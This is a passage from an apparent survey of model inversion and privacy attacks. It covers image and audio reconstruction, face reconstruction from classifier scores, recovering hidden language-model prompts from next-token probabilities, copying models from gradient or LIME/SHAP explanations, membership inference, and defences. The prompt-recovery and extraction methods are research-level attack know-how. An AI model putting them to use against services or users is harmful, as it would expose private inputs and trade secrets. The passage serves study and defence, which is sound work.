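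A retrieval test deals with this problem more directly. Glytsos and McFee (2026) ran one on music in *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, but the same test would work for pictures. They trained the same type of diffusion decoder for several audio encoders and reconstructed five-second clips. They then searched 26,367 clips for the closest match to each reconstruction. If the decoder had merely produced typical music of the right kind, the original would rarely be the closest match.

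| Encoder | Original ranked first | Descriptive tags shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| VGGish, trained to classify sounds | 0.4% | 73% |
| ConvNeXt, trained to classify sounds, full detail | 35.2% | 81% |
| EnCodec, trained to reproduce sound | 89.4% | 85% |

The reconstructions from VGGish shared most of their tags with the originals, so a listener might well have found them convincing. But the original clip could be identified from its reconstruction only once in 250 attempts. That is still about a hundred times better than chance, so VGGish keeps a little information about the particular recording. Glytsos and McFee note that the decoder may also cause a reconstruction to fail, so the test gives a minimum for what the encoder retains.

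*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) applied Mahendran and Vedaldi's search to VGG19, CLIP and DINOv2, another modern image encoder, without a pretrained generator. It used Deep Image Prior, which produces the image with an untrained network whose structure favours natural pictures. Because that network was not trained on photographs, it cannot add a face or building learned from them.

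Onoo and colleagues added noise to each representation before inverting it. In the lower layers of VGG19, they still recovered images very close to the originals when the correlation between the noisy and true representations had fallen to 0.3. Mahendran and Vedaldi had shown that many images can share nearly the same representation. Onoo and colleagues found that many different representations can also lead back to one image, because these layers store the same information many times over. An imperfect match between representations, such as FeatInv's 0.61, therefore does not by itself show that the picture is wrong. Someone still has to check particular details against the original photograph. The model's owner can do this, but an outsider who receives only the reconstruction cannot.

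## Inversion when only the outputs can be seen

A second neural network, called a decoder, can invert a model without gradients by learning to turn the model's outputs back into inputs. The decoder's builder sends the model many inputs, records the outputs, and trains the decoder to reproduce each input from its output. The trained decoder can then estimate the unknown input that produced a given output. An outsider with black-box access can do this with enough queries and a suitable collection of inputs.

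### Averages of possible photographs

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet, the image classifier that Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted by gradient search. They used the ImageNet photographs on which AlexNet was trained. Most of the decoders take the network's internal activations as input, so only the owner of a secret model could build them for it. The last one takes the 1,000 class scores, which are practically equivalent to the class probabilities that some interfaces return.

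Training minimises the squared difference between the real photograph, x, and the picture that the decoder g makes from the model's output, φ:

loss = average of ‖x − g(φ)‖²

If several photographs could have produced the same output, the decoder gets the lowest loss by producing their average, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Predicting 4 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, or 8 on average. Predicting 2 gives a squared error of 4 every time, so training pushes the decoder towards 2, even though the pixel is never 2.

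The average of the inputs that match an output may not itself produce that output. If a model returns the larger of two numbers, the inputs (4, 0) and (0, 4) both give 4. A decoder trained on equal numbers of each will return (2, 2), but the model returns 2 for that input. In images, averaging causes blur. Dosovitskiy and Brox use the amount of blur to judge how much information a layer has discarded, since a detail stays sharp only if most of the matching photographs share it.

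The decoder could be causing some of the blur. To check, the researchers also trained AlexNet and the decoder together to reproduce photographs, which gave much lower errors at the higher layers. A decoder of this design can therefore do better when the network keeps more information, and the researchers attribute the difference to the information AlexNet loses when it is trained only to classify.

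Even so, the class scores retained more information than Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures had suggested. The decoder recovered the colours and the rough positions of large objects, while the gradient search had produced sharper pictures with the wrong colours and positions. One likely reason is that the search accepted images whose scores differed from the target by several per cent, and those differences may have carried the missing information. So the varying positions of the flamingos may have made the class scores look less sensitive to position than they are.

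To find which scores carry this information, the researchers changed the colour of a red apple to green and blue, then ran the decoder on all the class scores, on the five largest alone, and on all except the five largest. The decoder could recover the colour from the full set, and the quality of the reconstructed picture depended mainly on the small scores outside the top five. An interface that returns only the top few classes therefore omits most of the information the scores contain about the picture.

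### Training a decoder without the original data

An outsider normally has neither the model's training data nor a complete list of its output probabilities. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) studies an inversion attack under these conditions. The attacker queries a face classifier with a collection of other pictures, called an auxiliary set, and trains a decoder on the outputs. The attacker then obtains the classifier's scores for a victim's photograph, perhaps because the victim posted the scores online, and uses the decoder to reconstruct the face.

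The main classifier recognised 530 people in small greyscale pictures. Yang and colleagues compared three auxiliary sets:

- other photographs of the same 530 people
- 195,727 photographs of different celebrities
- pictures of animals and vehicles

The reconstructions were better when the auxiliary set was closer to the classifier's own data. A decoder trained on celebrity photographs produced recognisable faces of people who were not in its training data, whereas one trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave poor results. In a similar test with handwritten digits, a decoder trained on some digits reconstructed others fairly well. The researchers judged these results by eye, from randomly chosen examples, and did not ask independent viewers to identify anyone.

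They handled incomplete scores by shortening the training lists to match those the attacker would see. If a victim's list contained only the ten largest of 530 scores, they trained the decoder on lists that kept the ten largest scores and set the rest to zero. Decoders trained on complete lists produced meaningless pictures from short ones, but decoders trained this way still produced recognisable faces.

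The classifier's developer can go further by training the classifier and the decoder together, so that the scores retain more of the picture. In one comparison, this lowered the average reconstruction loss from 0.1072 to 0.0085, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.3 to 76.8 per cent. Adding the celebrity photographs to the decoder's training data lowered the loss to 0.0083 without any change to the classifier. The first decoder's poor results therefore do not show that the scores lacked the information needed to reconstruct the pictures.

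### Searching for a typical image of a class

A decoder can also produce a picture of a class instead of a particular input. Yang and colleagues did this by giving the decoder a score of 1 for one person and 0 for everyone else. Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting*, object that the result is essentially an average of the auxiliary pictures that the classifier assigns to that person. They propose a search called Deep-BMI instead.

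Deep-BMI first trains a generator on public photographs of faces, without querying the target model. The generator turns any list of 20 numbers into a face. A search then adjusts the 20 numbers and sends each new face to the target, looking for the face with the highest confidence score for the chosen person. The attack needs the target to return only its top class and that class's confidence score. The generator keeps the search away from meaningless patterns, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's regularisers did.

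The researchers tested the method on a classifier that recognised 40 people, none of whom appeared in the generator's training data. Twenty-two participants tried to match the reconstructions to photographs, and could also answer that the person was absent. With the most successful search method, which used 10,000 queries for all 40 people, participants answered correctly 78 per cent of the time. With another, which used 230 queries per person, they answered correctly 71 per cent of the time. These rates are well above chance, but the study used only three randomly chosen reconstructions for each search method, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

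Dionysiou and colleagues compare their 10,000 queries with 244,306 for Yang and colleagues' approach. The larger figure is the number of celebrity photographs plus the number of photographs in the face classifier's own dataset. A decoder trained only on the celebrity photographs would need 195,727 queries, but it could then reconstruct any number of individual inputs, while Deep-BMI produces only typical images of a class.

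Which method ranks higher also depends on the measure. A separate classifier recognised the right person in 61 per cent of Deep-BMI's pictures and 53 per cent of those from Yang and colleagues' method. But Yang and colleagues' method had the higher pixel accuracy score, 18.0 against 13.5, where higher is better. Averaging tends to produce pictures that score well on pixel accuracy but are harder to recognise, because a blurred face is rarely far wrong at any one pixel but may not look like any particular person.

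Such an image can help explain a model by showing what the model associates with a class, but treating a high confidence score as proof that the image resembles the class is risky. Dionysiou and colleagues attacked a digit classifier using a generator trained on pictures of clothing. For each digit from 0 to 9, they found an image that the classifier scored at 0.9999 but that looked nothing like the digit.

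### Identifying what an unknown model was built for

All these methods assume that the outsider knows roughly what the model does. Someone who trains a face decoder, for example, must already know that the model works on faces. Investigators who seize a device containing an undocumented model may not know this. Zhang, Fang and colleagues developed a method for this situation in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation* (2023). It needs only the model's labels, without probabilities, and a large collection of pictures organised by subject. They used ImageNet, whose categories form a tree in which related subjects, such as airliners and warplanes, are close together.

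For each of the unknown model's classes, the method looks for a set of ImageNet categories with a high value of:

α × functional score + (1 − α) × semantic score

The functional score is the share of the pictures, including shifted, rotated and slightly noisy copies, that the model puts in the class. The semantic score is the average closeness of the chosen categories, where the closeness of two categories is 1 divided by the number of steps between them in the tree. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

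The semantic score excludes accidental matches. For the "airplane" class of one test model, the functional scores were 0.94 for airliners, 0.84 for warplanes and 0.74 for hammerhead sharks. Suppose the two kinds of aircraft are two steps apart in the tree, sharks are ten steps from each, and α is 0.5. The aircraft alone have an average functional score of 0.89 and a semantic score of 0.5, for a total of about 0.70. Adding the sharks lowers the functional score to 0.84 and the semantic score to 0.23, so the total falls to about 0.54. Comparing every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm groups neighbouring categories with high functional scores and chooses the best group.

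This model had ten known classes. On the functional score alone, the best match was close to the truth for nine of them. For "truck", the best match was "entertainment center", with a score of 0.96, probably because both are large and rectangular. Such a mistake would mislead an investigator, but it also suggests that the model responds to the shape of a truck even when no truck is present.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the selected pictures by training copies of the model on them. The copies' accuracy indicates how well the pictures represent the model's original subject matter.

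| Source of 5,000 training pictures | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The model's own kind of data | 81.3% |
| ImageNet pictures chosen by the full method | 72.0% |
| ImageNet pictures chosen by functional score alone | 63.0% |
| Caltech 101, a general picture collection | 45.5% |
| Random ImageNet pictures | 35.5% |

They also examined two undocumented models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The first had 1,000 classes, and the search matched 991 of them to single ImageNet categories. Used as an ImageNet classifier, the model was right on 69.5 per cent of the test pictures and 99.5 per cent of the training pictures. The much higher score on the training pictures is strong evidence that the model had been trained on them.

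The search matched all three of the second model's classes to plants. Further tests with separate collections gave an average functional score of 0.36 for flowers and 0.83 for leaves. The highest score was for a tree in the bean family, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model classifies leaves resembling bean leaves. The repository's name contained the word "beans", which supports their conclusion but makes the case a weaker test of the method. They did not establish how the three classes differed, so the investigation identified the model's subject but did not explain its decisions.

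A model's owner can deliberately make such a search give misleading results. The researchers trained a digit classifier with 500 extra pictures in each class, such as aeroplanes labelled as the digit 0. The classifier still recognised 99.2 per cent of digits correctly, but the search identified the class for 0 as aircraft. The method finds inputs that a model responds to consistently, which may not be the inputs its owner uses it for.

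### Recovering prompts from probabilities

A language model's probabilities also contain information about its input. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to recover hidden prompts, such as the instructions a company places before a user's question. Recovering these instructions would explain part of a service's behaviour, but could also expose trade secrets or private information.

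The researchers first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and recorded a model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. The overall difference between the two sets of probabilities could fall to almost nothing further from the changed word, but the exact numbers still differed, mostly for unlikely tokens. The small probabilities held much of the information about the input.

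They then trained a decoder on about 2.3 million prompts, paired with the next-token probabilities from Llama 2, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The decoder was a small language model, so it had already learned what ordinary text looks like. It reproduced 27 per cent of held-out prompts exactly for the base version of Llama 2 and 23 per cent for the chat version. The researchers also tried asking Llama 2 to repeat the earlier text. With the base version, the best of their 20 requests recovered 36.5 per cent of prompts, although they identified the best one only after seeing the results. None of the requests recovered an exact prompt from the chat version.

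Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved the decoder by giving it probabilities from many successive tokens of the answer, since some parts of a prompt affect only later tokens. A full list for every token would have been too large, so they used a mathematical shortcut. A language model computes its probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, the final hidden state, h. Each token i has its own list of weights, w(i), and the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get the token's score, w(i) · h. For any two tokens:

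log p(i) − log p(j) = (w(i) − w(j)) · h

A model might have a hidden state of two numbers, (2, 1), and a vocabulary of four tokens with weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The tokens' scores are then 2, 1, 3 and 0, and their probabilities are about 0.237, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.032. Subtracting the logarithm of the fourth probability from the logarithms of the first two gives 2 and 1, the hidden state. The third token adds no information, because its difference, 3, is the sum of the other two. An outsider who does not know the weights gets only a mixture of the hidden numbers, but a decoder can learn from the mixture equally well.

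The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly. Nazir and colleagues' decoder used probabilities from 32 tokens of each answer. O2P (output-to-prompt) is an earlier method that uses only text.

| Model and method | Prompts similar to the training data | Programming prompts | Conversational prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, Morris and colleagues | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
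| Llama 2 Chat, O2P | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Nazir and colleagues | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, Nazir and colleagues | 32.6 | 21.6 | 5.1 |

With more training and 64 tokens, the figure for Llama 2 Chat rose to 51 per cent on prompts similar to the training data. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 is harder to invert because its developer trained it more thoroughly to follow instructions and avoid harm.

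These results come from open models, where the researchers could obtain as many probabilities as they needed. The decoder also requires answers to about two million known prompts, which would be expensive for an outsider who paid for each query. As with images, recovering a detail does not show that it affected the answer.

### Why distinct internal states do not reveal the prompt

The 2025 paper *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* argues that language models are injective, meaning that different prompts give different internal states. If this is correct, a model's internal state uniquely identifies its prompt, and an owner who stores the states may in effect be storing what users wrote.

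If exact probabilities determine the final hidden state, as in the algebra above, and no two prompts share a final hidden state, then no two prompts share the same exact probabilities. This injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits a given set of probabilities, but it does not provide a practical way to find it. The best decoder for Llama 2 Chat failed on about half of the prompts.

Text contains much less information than probabilities. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.90 to one prompt and 0.91 to another. The internal states differ, but a person who sees "yes" has almost no basis for telling which prompt produced it. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 0.005, half the difference, would take about 3,600 separate answers to the same hidden prompt. If the model always returns its most probable token, both prompts produce "yes" every time, so repetition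 does not help.

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes a language model as a random function of its prompt and distinguishes two cases, depending on whose prompt is hidden. Someone trying to recover a service's own instructions can collect answers to many questions, but someone trying to recover another user's prompt sees only one answer.

Text can still provide good clues, since a long answer often repeats or implies much of the question. O2P's 21 per cent shows that exact recovery is sometimes possible. But a decoder working from text has to choose the most plausible of many prompts that fit. The answer "Bogotá" could follow a question about Colombia's capital or the location of El Dorado airport, and we cannot use injectivity to determine which one the user asked.

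### Details that come from the decoder's training data

Like a diffusion model, a decoder fills gaps with whatever was common in its training data. For example, Dosovitskiy and Brox computed three older image representations, including HOG and SIFT, from greyscale pictures, so the representations contained no colour, but trained the decoders to produce colour photographs. The decoders often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly. They left some areas grey, including people in one picture, and occasionally chose the wrong colour.

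The three decoders usually agreed on the colours, including some that were wrong. They were all trained on ImageNet, so their agreement reflected that shared training and was not evidence about the original picture.

Yang and colleagues' reconstructions of faces show that a decoder can rely more on its training data when it has less of the model's output. For one photograph of a person seen from the side, the decoder produced a frontal face when it had the 10 or 50 largest scores, and a side view when it had 100. The auxiliary set the researchers had chosen for training contained mostly frontal faces. With fewer scores to determine the pose, the decoder apparently defaulted to the most common one in that set, and nothing in the resulting image indicated that the pose was a guess.

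Errors in recovered text can be equally hard to see. Morris and colleagues trained a decoder on sampled answers instead of probabilities. It recovered no prompt exactly, but its guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the real prompts. A weak baseline, in which GPT-3.5 guessed the prompt from a few examples and a list of likely next tokens, scored 0.78, so a high score is weak evidence that the details are correct.

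An outsider who can query the model can check the decoder by testing it on new inputs of their own and comparing the reconstructions with the originals. The result applies only to hidden inputs of the same kind. For the base version of Llama 2, Morris and colleagues' decoder recovered 27 per cent of prompts similar to its training data, but only 6 per cent of conversational prompts from another collection. Someone trying to recover an unknown prompt may not know which rate to expect.

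## What explanations disclose about the model and its data

Explanations can reveal a hidden model, although Doshi-Velez and colleagues' argument for explaining a model while keeping it closed assumes that they do not. An explanation can contain far more information than a prediction, and researchers have used explanations to copy hidden models, reconstruct photographs that people submitted, and work out whose records were in the training data.

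The risk of disclosure depends on who produces the explanation. An outsider who runs LIME has already seen every model output used to build the explanation, so it discloses nothing new to them. But the model's owner can run thousands of extra queries, or calculate exact gradients, and then give the result to someone who could not have obtained it as easily.

### A linear model and one explanation

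The simplest case is a linear model with d features:

f(x) = w · x + b

Here w is a list of d weights, w · x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant. The gradient of this function is w for every input, so a single explanation that gives the exact gradient discloses all the weights. One prediction then gives the constant, because b = f(x) − w · x.

Suppose a bank's score rises by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, falls by 0.1 for every debt in arrears, and has a constant of 0.2. An applicant who earns £45,000 and has one debt in arrears gets a score of 0.55 and the explanation (0.01, −0.1). She can work out that the constant is 0.55 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.2, and then calculate anyone's score from their income and number of debts in arrears.

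Without the explanation, she would need d + 1 queries for a model with d features, because there are d + 1 unknown numbers and each prediction gives one equation. This model would take three. She could resubmit the form with an income of £46,000, which scores 0.56, and again with her real income and two debts, which scores 0.45. If all three forms listed one debt, however, she could not separate the effect of the debt from the constant. Submitting two extra forms is easy, but a model with 784 features would need 785 queries.

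*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) describes the linear case without a constant and extends it to a model that turns w · x into a probability f. The gradient is w × f × (1 − f), so the outsider divides it by f × (1 − f) to get w. If the probability is 0.9 and the gradient for one feature is 0.0045, the weight is 0.0045/0.09, or 0.05.

LIME discloses a linear model less directly, because its weights for tabular data also depend on the bins. Someone who knows the bins can usually correct for them and recover the model's coefficient, but not when the weight is zero, as it was with five bins in the earlier income example. An applicant in a different bin would receive a more revealing weight.

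### Networks rebuilt from gradients

A neural network's gradient varies with the input, so one explanation is not enough. Milli and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = Σ w(i) × max(A(i) · x, 0), summed over all h units

Each unit contributes only where A(i) · x is positive. The gradient therefore stays constant across a region of inputs and changes abruptly where a unit switches on or off. If f = 2 × max(x₁, 0) + 3 × max(x₂, 0), the gradient is (2, 3) at the point (1, 1) and (0, 3) at (−1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), is the first unit's contribution to the gradient.

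The algorithm moves along a random line through the possible inputs and repeatedly halves the interval in which the gradient changes, until only one hidden unit can be responsible. It then uses 2h more predictions, where h is the number of hidden units, to determine on which side of its boundary each unit is active. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to h log h, regardless of the number of input features, d. With predictions alone, an outsider needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to d × h. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others', which rules out networks with more hidden units than input features.

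For other networks, the researchers trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the hidden model. They tested the method on handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

| Hidden model | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, digits | 1 | 784 | As accurate as the original |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 10 | 1,000 | 95% accurate |
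| Small convolutional network, photographs | 100 | 10,000 | As accurate as the original |

For two deeper networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold. The advantage was larger when the outsider had no suitable pictures and sent random noise. With noise, ten gradient queries produced a digit classifier with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent from 10,000 predictions.

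These counts treat a gradient and a prediction as one query each, though a gradient for a digit contains 784 numbers. An outsider who estimated ten gradients by changing one pixel at a time would need 7,850 queries, more than the 1,000 predictions that were enough to copy the network directly. The danger therefore arises when the owner calculates exact gradients and releases them. The copies in the table also had the same architecture as the originals. Gradients usually still helped when the architectures differed, but they made little difference when the researchers used one of the deeper networks, ResNet-18, to copy the other, VGG11.

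Owners often smooth gradients before showing them to users. SmoothGrad, one such method, averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the input. It made practically no difference to the number of queries.

### Copies made with LIME and SHAP

Many commercial services offer LIME or SHAP explanations instead of gradients. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) describes an attack on simple models through an interface that returns only a label and one of these explanations. LIME divides numeric features into bins, and its explanations for tabular data include the bin boundaries. In one example, the attacker sent a sample with a humidity of 91.71 to a model that matches crops to growing conditions, and the explanation put the nearest boundary at 88.50. The attacker lowered the humidity to 88.49, sent the new sample, and could repeat the process with the next explanation. The attacker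 trains a copy of the model on these samples and the labels it returns.

SHAP gives the importance of each feature but no boundaries. The attacker therefore knows which features to change but has to guess how far.

The table shows how often the copies gave the same label as the hidden model on test data. This is the fidelity measure from the bank example.

| Data and hidden model | Explanation | Queries | Agreement | Queries in earlier attacks, for full agreement |
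|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, decision tree | LIME | 10 | 100% | 246 and 361 |
| Iris flowers, logistic regression | LIME | 100 | 100% | 644 |
| Census incomes, logistic regression | SHAP | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,485 |
| Census incomes, decision tree | SHAP | 1,000 | 93.7% | 18,323 and 244,188 |

The figures in the last column come from other papers, whose attacks worked under different conditions. One, for example, used the model's confidence values. Oksuz and colleagues also started their attacker with some real examples, one from each class for LIME and five for SHAP. On a breast cancer dataset, these examples were enough to train a fairly accurate copy without any queries. They compared their method with an attacker who sent no queries and with the published results of other attacks, but not with the same attacker using only labels. The results show that a few hundred explained answers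 can be enough to copy a simple model, but not how much the explanations contributed.

Agreement depended heavily on how many features the attacker varied. For the logistic regression on census incomes, with LIME, it never exceeded 77 per cent when the attacker varied only the most important feature, but it reached 95 per cent with the top five. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the length of LIME's explanations to help the reader, and this limit may therefore also protect the model's owner.

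### From genes to faces

Unlike model theft, which harms the model's owner, an inversion attack harms the people whose data the model has processed. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues began this line of research in 2014 with a model for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They showed that someone with the model and some facts about a patient could infer details of the patient's genes. Suppose the recommended dose is 5 milligrams for a 60-year-old with a certain gene variant and 7 milligrams for one without it. A 60-year-old who takes 5 milligrams probably has the variant.

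In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied the idea to face recognition by searching for an image that the model would confidently assign to a particular person. The method produced one image for each person. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) that it performed much worse than later attacks.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to recover the particular photograph that a user had submitted. They assumed that the attacker had black-box access to the model, a separate collection of faces, and the model's output and explanation for that photograph, perhaps from a data breach or a social media post. The attacker trains a decoder that takes both the output and the explanation as inputs, whereas other decoders use the output alone. The best design preserved the position of each part of the explanation, which helped the decoder place facial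 features.

In the main experiment, the hidden model recognised six emotions, and a separate classifier was used to identify the person in each reconstruction. Explanations increased the classifier's accuracy by a factor of up to 33. When the hidden model identified celebrities instead, the factor was up to 2.4.

The two factors are so different partly because six emotion scores contain little information about who someone is, while 1,000 identity scores contain a good deal. If the emotion scores had allowed only a random guess among the dataset's 115 people, a 33-fold improvement would have raised the success rate from 0.9 to about 29 per cent. An owner might reasonably regard emotion scores as anonymous, but could not assume that explanations of those scores are anonymous too.

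The kind of explanation also mattered. From least to most revealing, the four types were:

- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output back through the network and divides it among the pixels
- gradients
- Grad-CAM, a coarse map of the regions that most influenced the answer
- gradients multiplied by the input

The last type leaked the most because every entry contains the value of a pixel. An attacker who also had the plain gradient could divide the explanation by it and recover the pixel exactly, wherever the gradient was not zero. Several explanations of one decision also revealed more than a single one. When the model gave a Grad-CAM map for each possible emotion, the factor rose from 33 to 39. Users have a good reason to want these maps, which help explain why the model did not choose a different emotion.

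Withholding explanations removed only part of the risk. The attacker could build a separate model from other faces, generate explanations from it, and train a network to guess the explanation from the hidden model's prediction. This improved identification by a factor of up to 2.15. The guessed explanation apparently helps the decoder make better use of the prediction. It cannot add information about the person, because the attacker calculates it from that prediction.

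### Whether someone's record was in the training data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the data had cancer. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) tested whether explanations make such attacks possible. Half the records in each test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

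The attack relies on a side effect of training, which tends to move the model's decision boundary away from the training records. Small changes to one of these records therefore hardly affect the output, and the entries of its gradient are small. The researchers measured how much the entries v(i) vary around their average, m:

variance = Σ (v(i) − m)²

A gradient of (0.01, −0.02, 0.01) has a variance of 0.0006, and (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) has a variance of 0.78. With a threshold of 0.1, an attacker would guess that only the first record was in the training data. The attacker can find a good threshold by training imitation models on similar data, and three were enough for nearly the best possible results.

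| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' purchases | 100% | 75% | Succeeded |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Succeeded |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 97% | 29% | Failed |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 53% | Failed |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | Failed |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | Failed |

A large gap between training and test accuracy is a sign that a model has memorised its training data. The last two models had hardly any gap, and no attack on them succeeded, with or without explanations. The photograph models had memorised a lot, but the variance differed so much from one picture to the next that a single threshold was useless.

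Even where the attack succeeded, the gradient added little for an attacker who could also see the model's probabilities. Combining the two worked only as well as using the better one alone. Gradients are most dangerous when an interface returns a label and an explanation but withholds the probabilities.

Attacks that used LIME or SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. The evidence on LIME is limited because its explanations take so long to compute that Shokri and colleagues had to use models trained on only 1,000 records. In these smaller tests the gradient attack also failed on the purchase data, so little can be learned about LIME from that result. The hospital data provide a better comparison because the gradient attack succeeded there and the LIME attack did not.

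The researchers suspect that LIME protects the training data because the model's answers to unrealistic perturbed samples may have little to do with what it learned. This would be a weakness in LIME's explanations. If a model has memorised a patient's record, a good explanation of its answer for that patient ought to reflect this. An explanation that protects the training data can also still expose the model. SmoothGrad resisted these attacks but was as useful as the plain gradient for copying a model.

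The most revealing explanations were training records themselves. Some methods explain a decision by listing the records that influenced it most, and a training record is often among the strongest influences on its own prediction. Repeated queries could recover almost the whole training set when the data had many features. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities faced a higher risk of exposure.

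### Adding noise to an explanation

A model's owner can use cryptography, as ExpProof does, to prove where an explanation came from while keeping the weights hidden. The recipient still reads the explanation, so the owner has to change its content to limit what it discloses.

*Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents GNIME, a defence against attacks like those of Zhao and colleagues. It trains two networks in turn. The first is trained to reconstruct the photograph from the explanation, and the second adds noise to the explanation to prevent this while changing it as little as possible. The model's owner then runs the second network on every explanation before releasing it. In face-recognition tests, GNIME reduced a classifier's accuracy in identifying the reconstructed faces by up to 84.8 per cent.

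Jeong and colleagues describe the noise as imperceptible and report that the explanations still serve their original purpose, so a user who wants to see which part of a picture mattered should lose little. An examiner who needs exact numbers loses more, because the noisy values are no longer the model's own gradients. The noise generator is trained to defeat one particular attacking network, so a different attack may do better, and the model's predictions still leak as much as they did before.

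Ordinary random noise was a poor defense against model extraction. When Oksuz and colleagues added new noise to LIME's boundaries for every query, the attacker's copies of the model improved, because the altered boundaries led the attacker to a wider variety of samples. Enough noise to stop the attack produced impossible boundaries and damaged the explanations more than it damaged the copies. Limiting the number of queries slows an attacker without making explanations less accurate, but it also restricts honest examiners.

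### Explanations from pooled decisions

An owner could also leave the explaining to the people affected by the model's decisions. In *Collaborative Explanation of Deep Models with Limited Interaction for Trade Secret and Privacy Preservation* (2019), Domingo-Ferrer, Pérez-Solà and Blanco-Justicia propose that people pool the decisions they have received and derive approximate rules from them. The method requires few or no queries to the algorithm and is meant to protect both these people's data and the owner's trade secrets.

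The owner discloses little beyond the decisions, but the pooled cases limit how good the rules can be. If the group sends no queries, it faces the same problem as the outsiders studying COMPAS, who could not always separate the effect of race from that of age in their records. More queries would make the rules more faithful to the model but also closer to a working copy of it, so the owner can keep the model secret only while the explanation remains rough.

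### Faithful rules that hide the boundary

Cynthia Rudin has argued for readable models, but they pose a commercial problem for companies because they are easy to copy. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) propose that a company use a readable model, keep it secret, and release only carefully chosen parts of its rules.

The Faithful Defense method works with decision sets, which are lists of rules. The model refuses an applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule, and the company must explain each refusal. An explanation counts as faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant met, even if it adds other conditions that are true of the applicant. If the rule is "income below £5,000", the company may tell a 19-year-old that the model refuses people with "income below £5,000 and age 20 or under". This is true,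 but it conceals that the model also refuses older people with the same income.

The algorithm chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation applies to as few people in the company's data as possible, within a maximum length. Suppose 200 past applicants earned less than £5,000, of whom 120 were unemployed and 30 were aged 20 or under. For an unemployed 19-year-old, the algorithm would add the condition on age, and the explanation would describe only 15 per cent of the people the rule covers. The algorithm can solve the problem exactly, or use a quicker step-by-step method with the same 63 per cent guarantee as LIME's submodular pick. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the company repeats it.

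Zhong and colleagues report that the method protected models effectively against three attack strategies. They accept that an attacker will eventually collect enough answers to build an accurate copy, and aim only to delay this.

By their definition, the method sacrifices no fidelity, because everyone who fits the explanation gets the same decision, whereas one of Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors may have exceptions. But the applicant learns less from the explanation, because Faithful Defense deliberately includes conditions that make no difference. An anchor leaves these out so that it covers as many cases as possible. The 19-year-old may conclude that she should apply again when she is 21, although the model would refuse her then too. She may even believe that the bank discriminated against her because of her age, although its rule doesn't use age.

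Zhong and colleagues defend the extra conditions by pointing out that the company could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everybody older, without changing any decision. The first rule would then be the complete reason for the refusal. This is logically correct, but it does not show whether a different age would have changed the result, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought an explanation should be able to show. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the company could attach a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but the applicant would still not learn that age was irrelevant. She could find out by resubmitting the form with only the age changed, if the bank allowed it, and a competitor trying to copy the model would send the same query.

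## ExpProof, a proof that an explanation came from the committed model

Suppose a bank uses a secret model to refuse a loan application, and tells the applicant that her low income and two late payments counted most against her. European law entitles many people in her position to an explanation, but she cannot tell whether this one describes the model the bank used. ExpProof is a cryptographic system that could let the bank prove that the explanation does describe that model, without showing her the model. How useful the proof would be depends on what the law requires and whether she could check the explanation another way.

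### What European law requires

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain how the assessment worked. The agency replied that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit.

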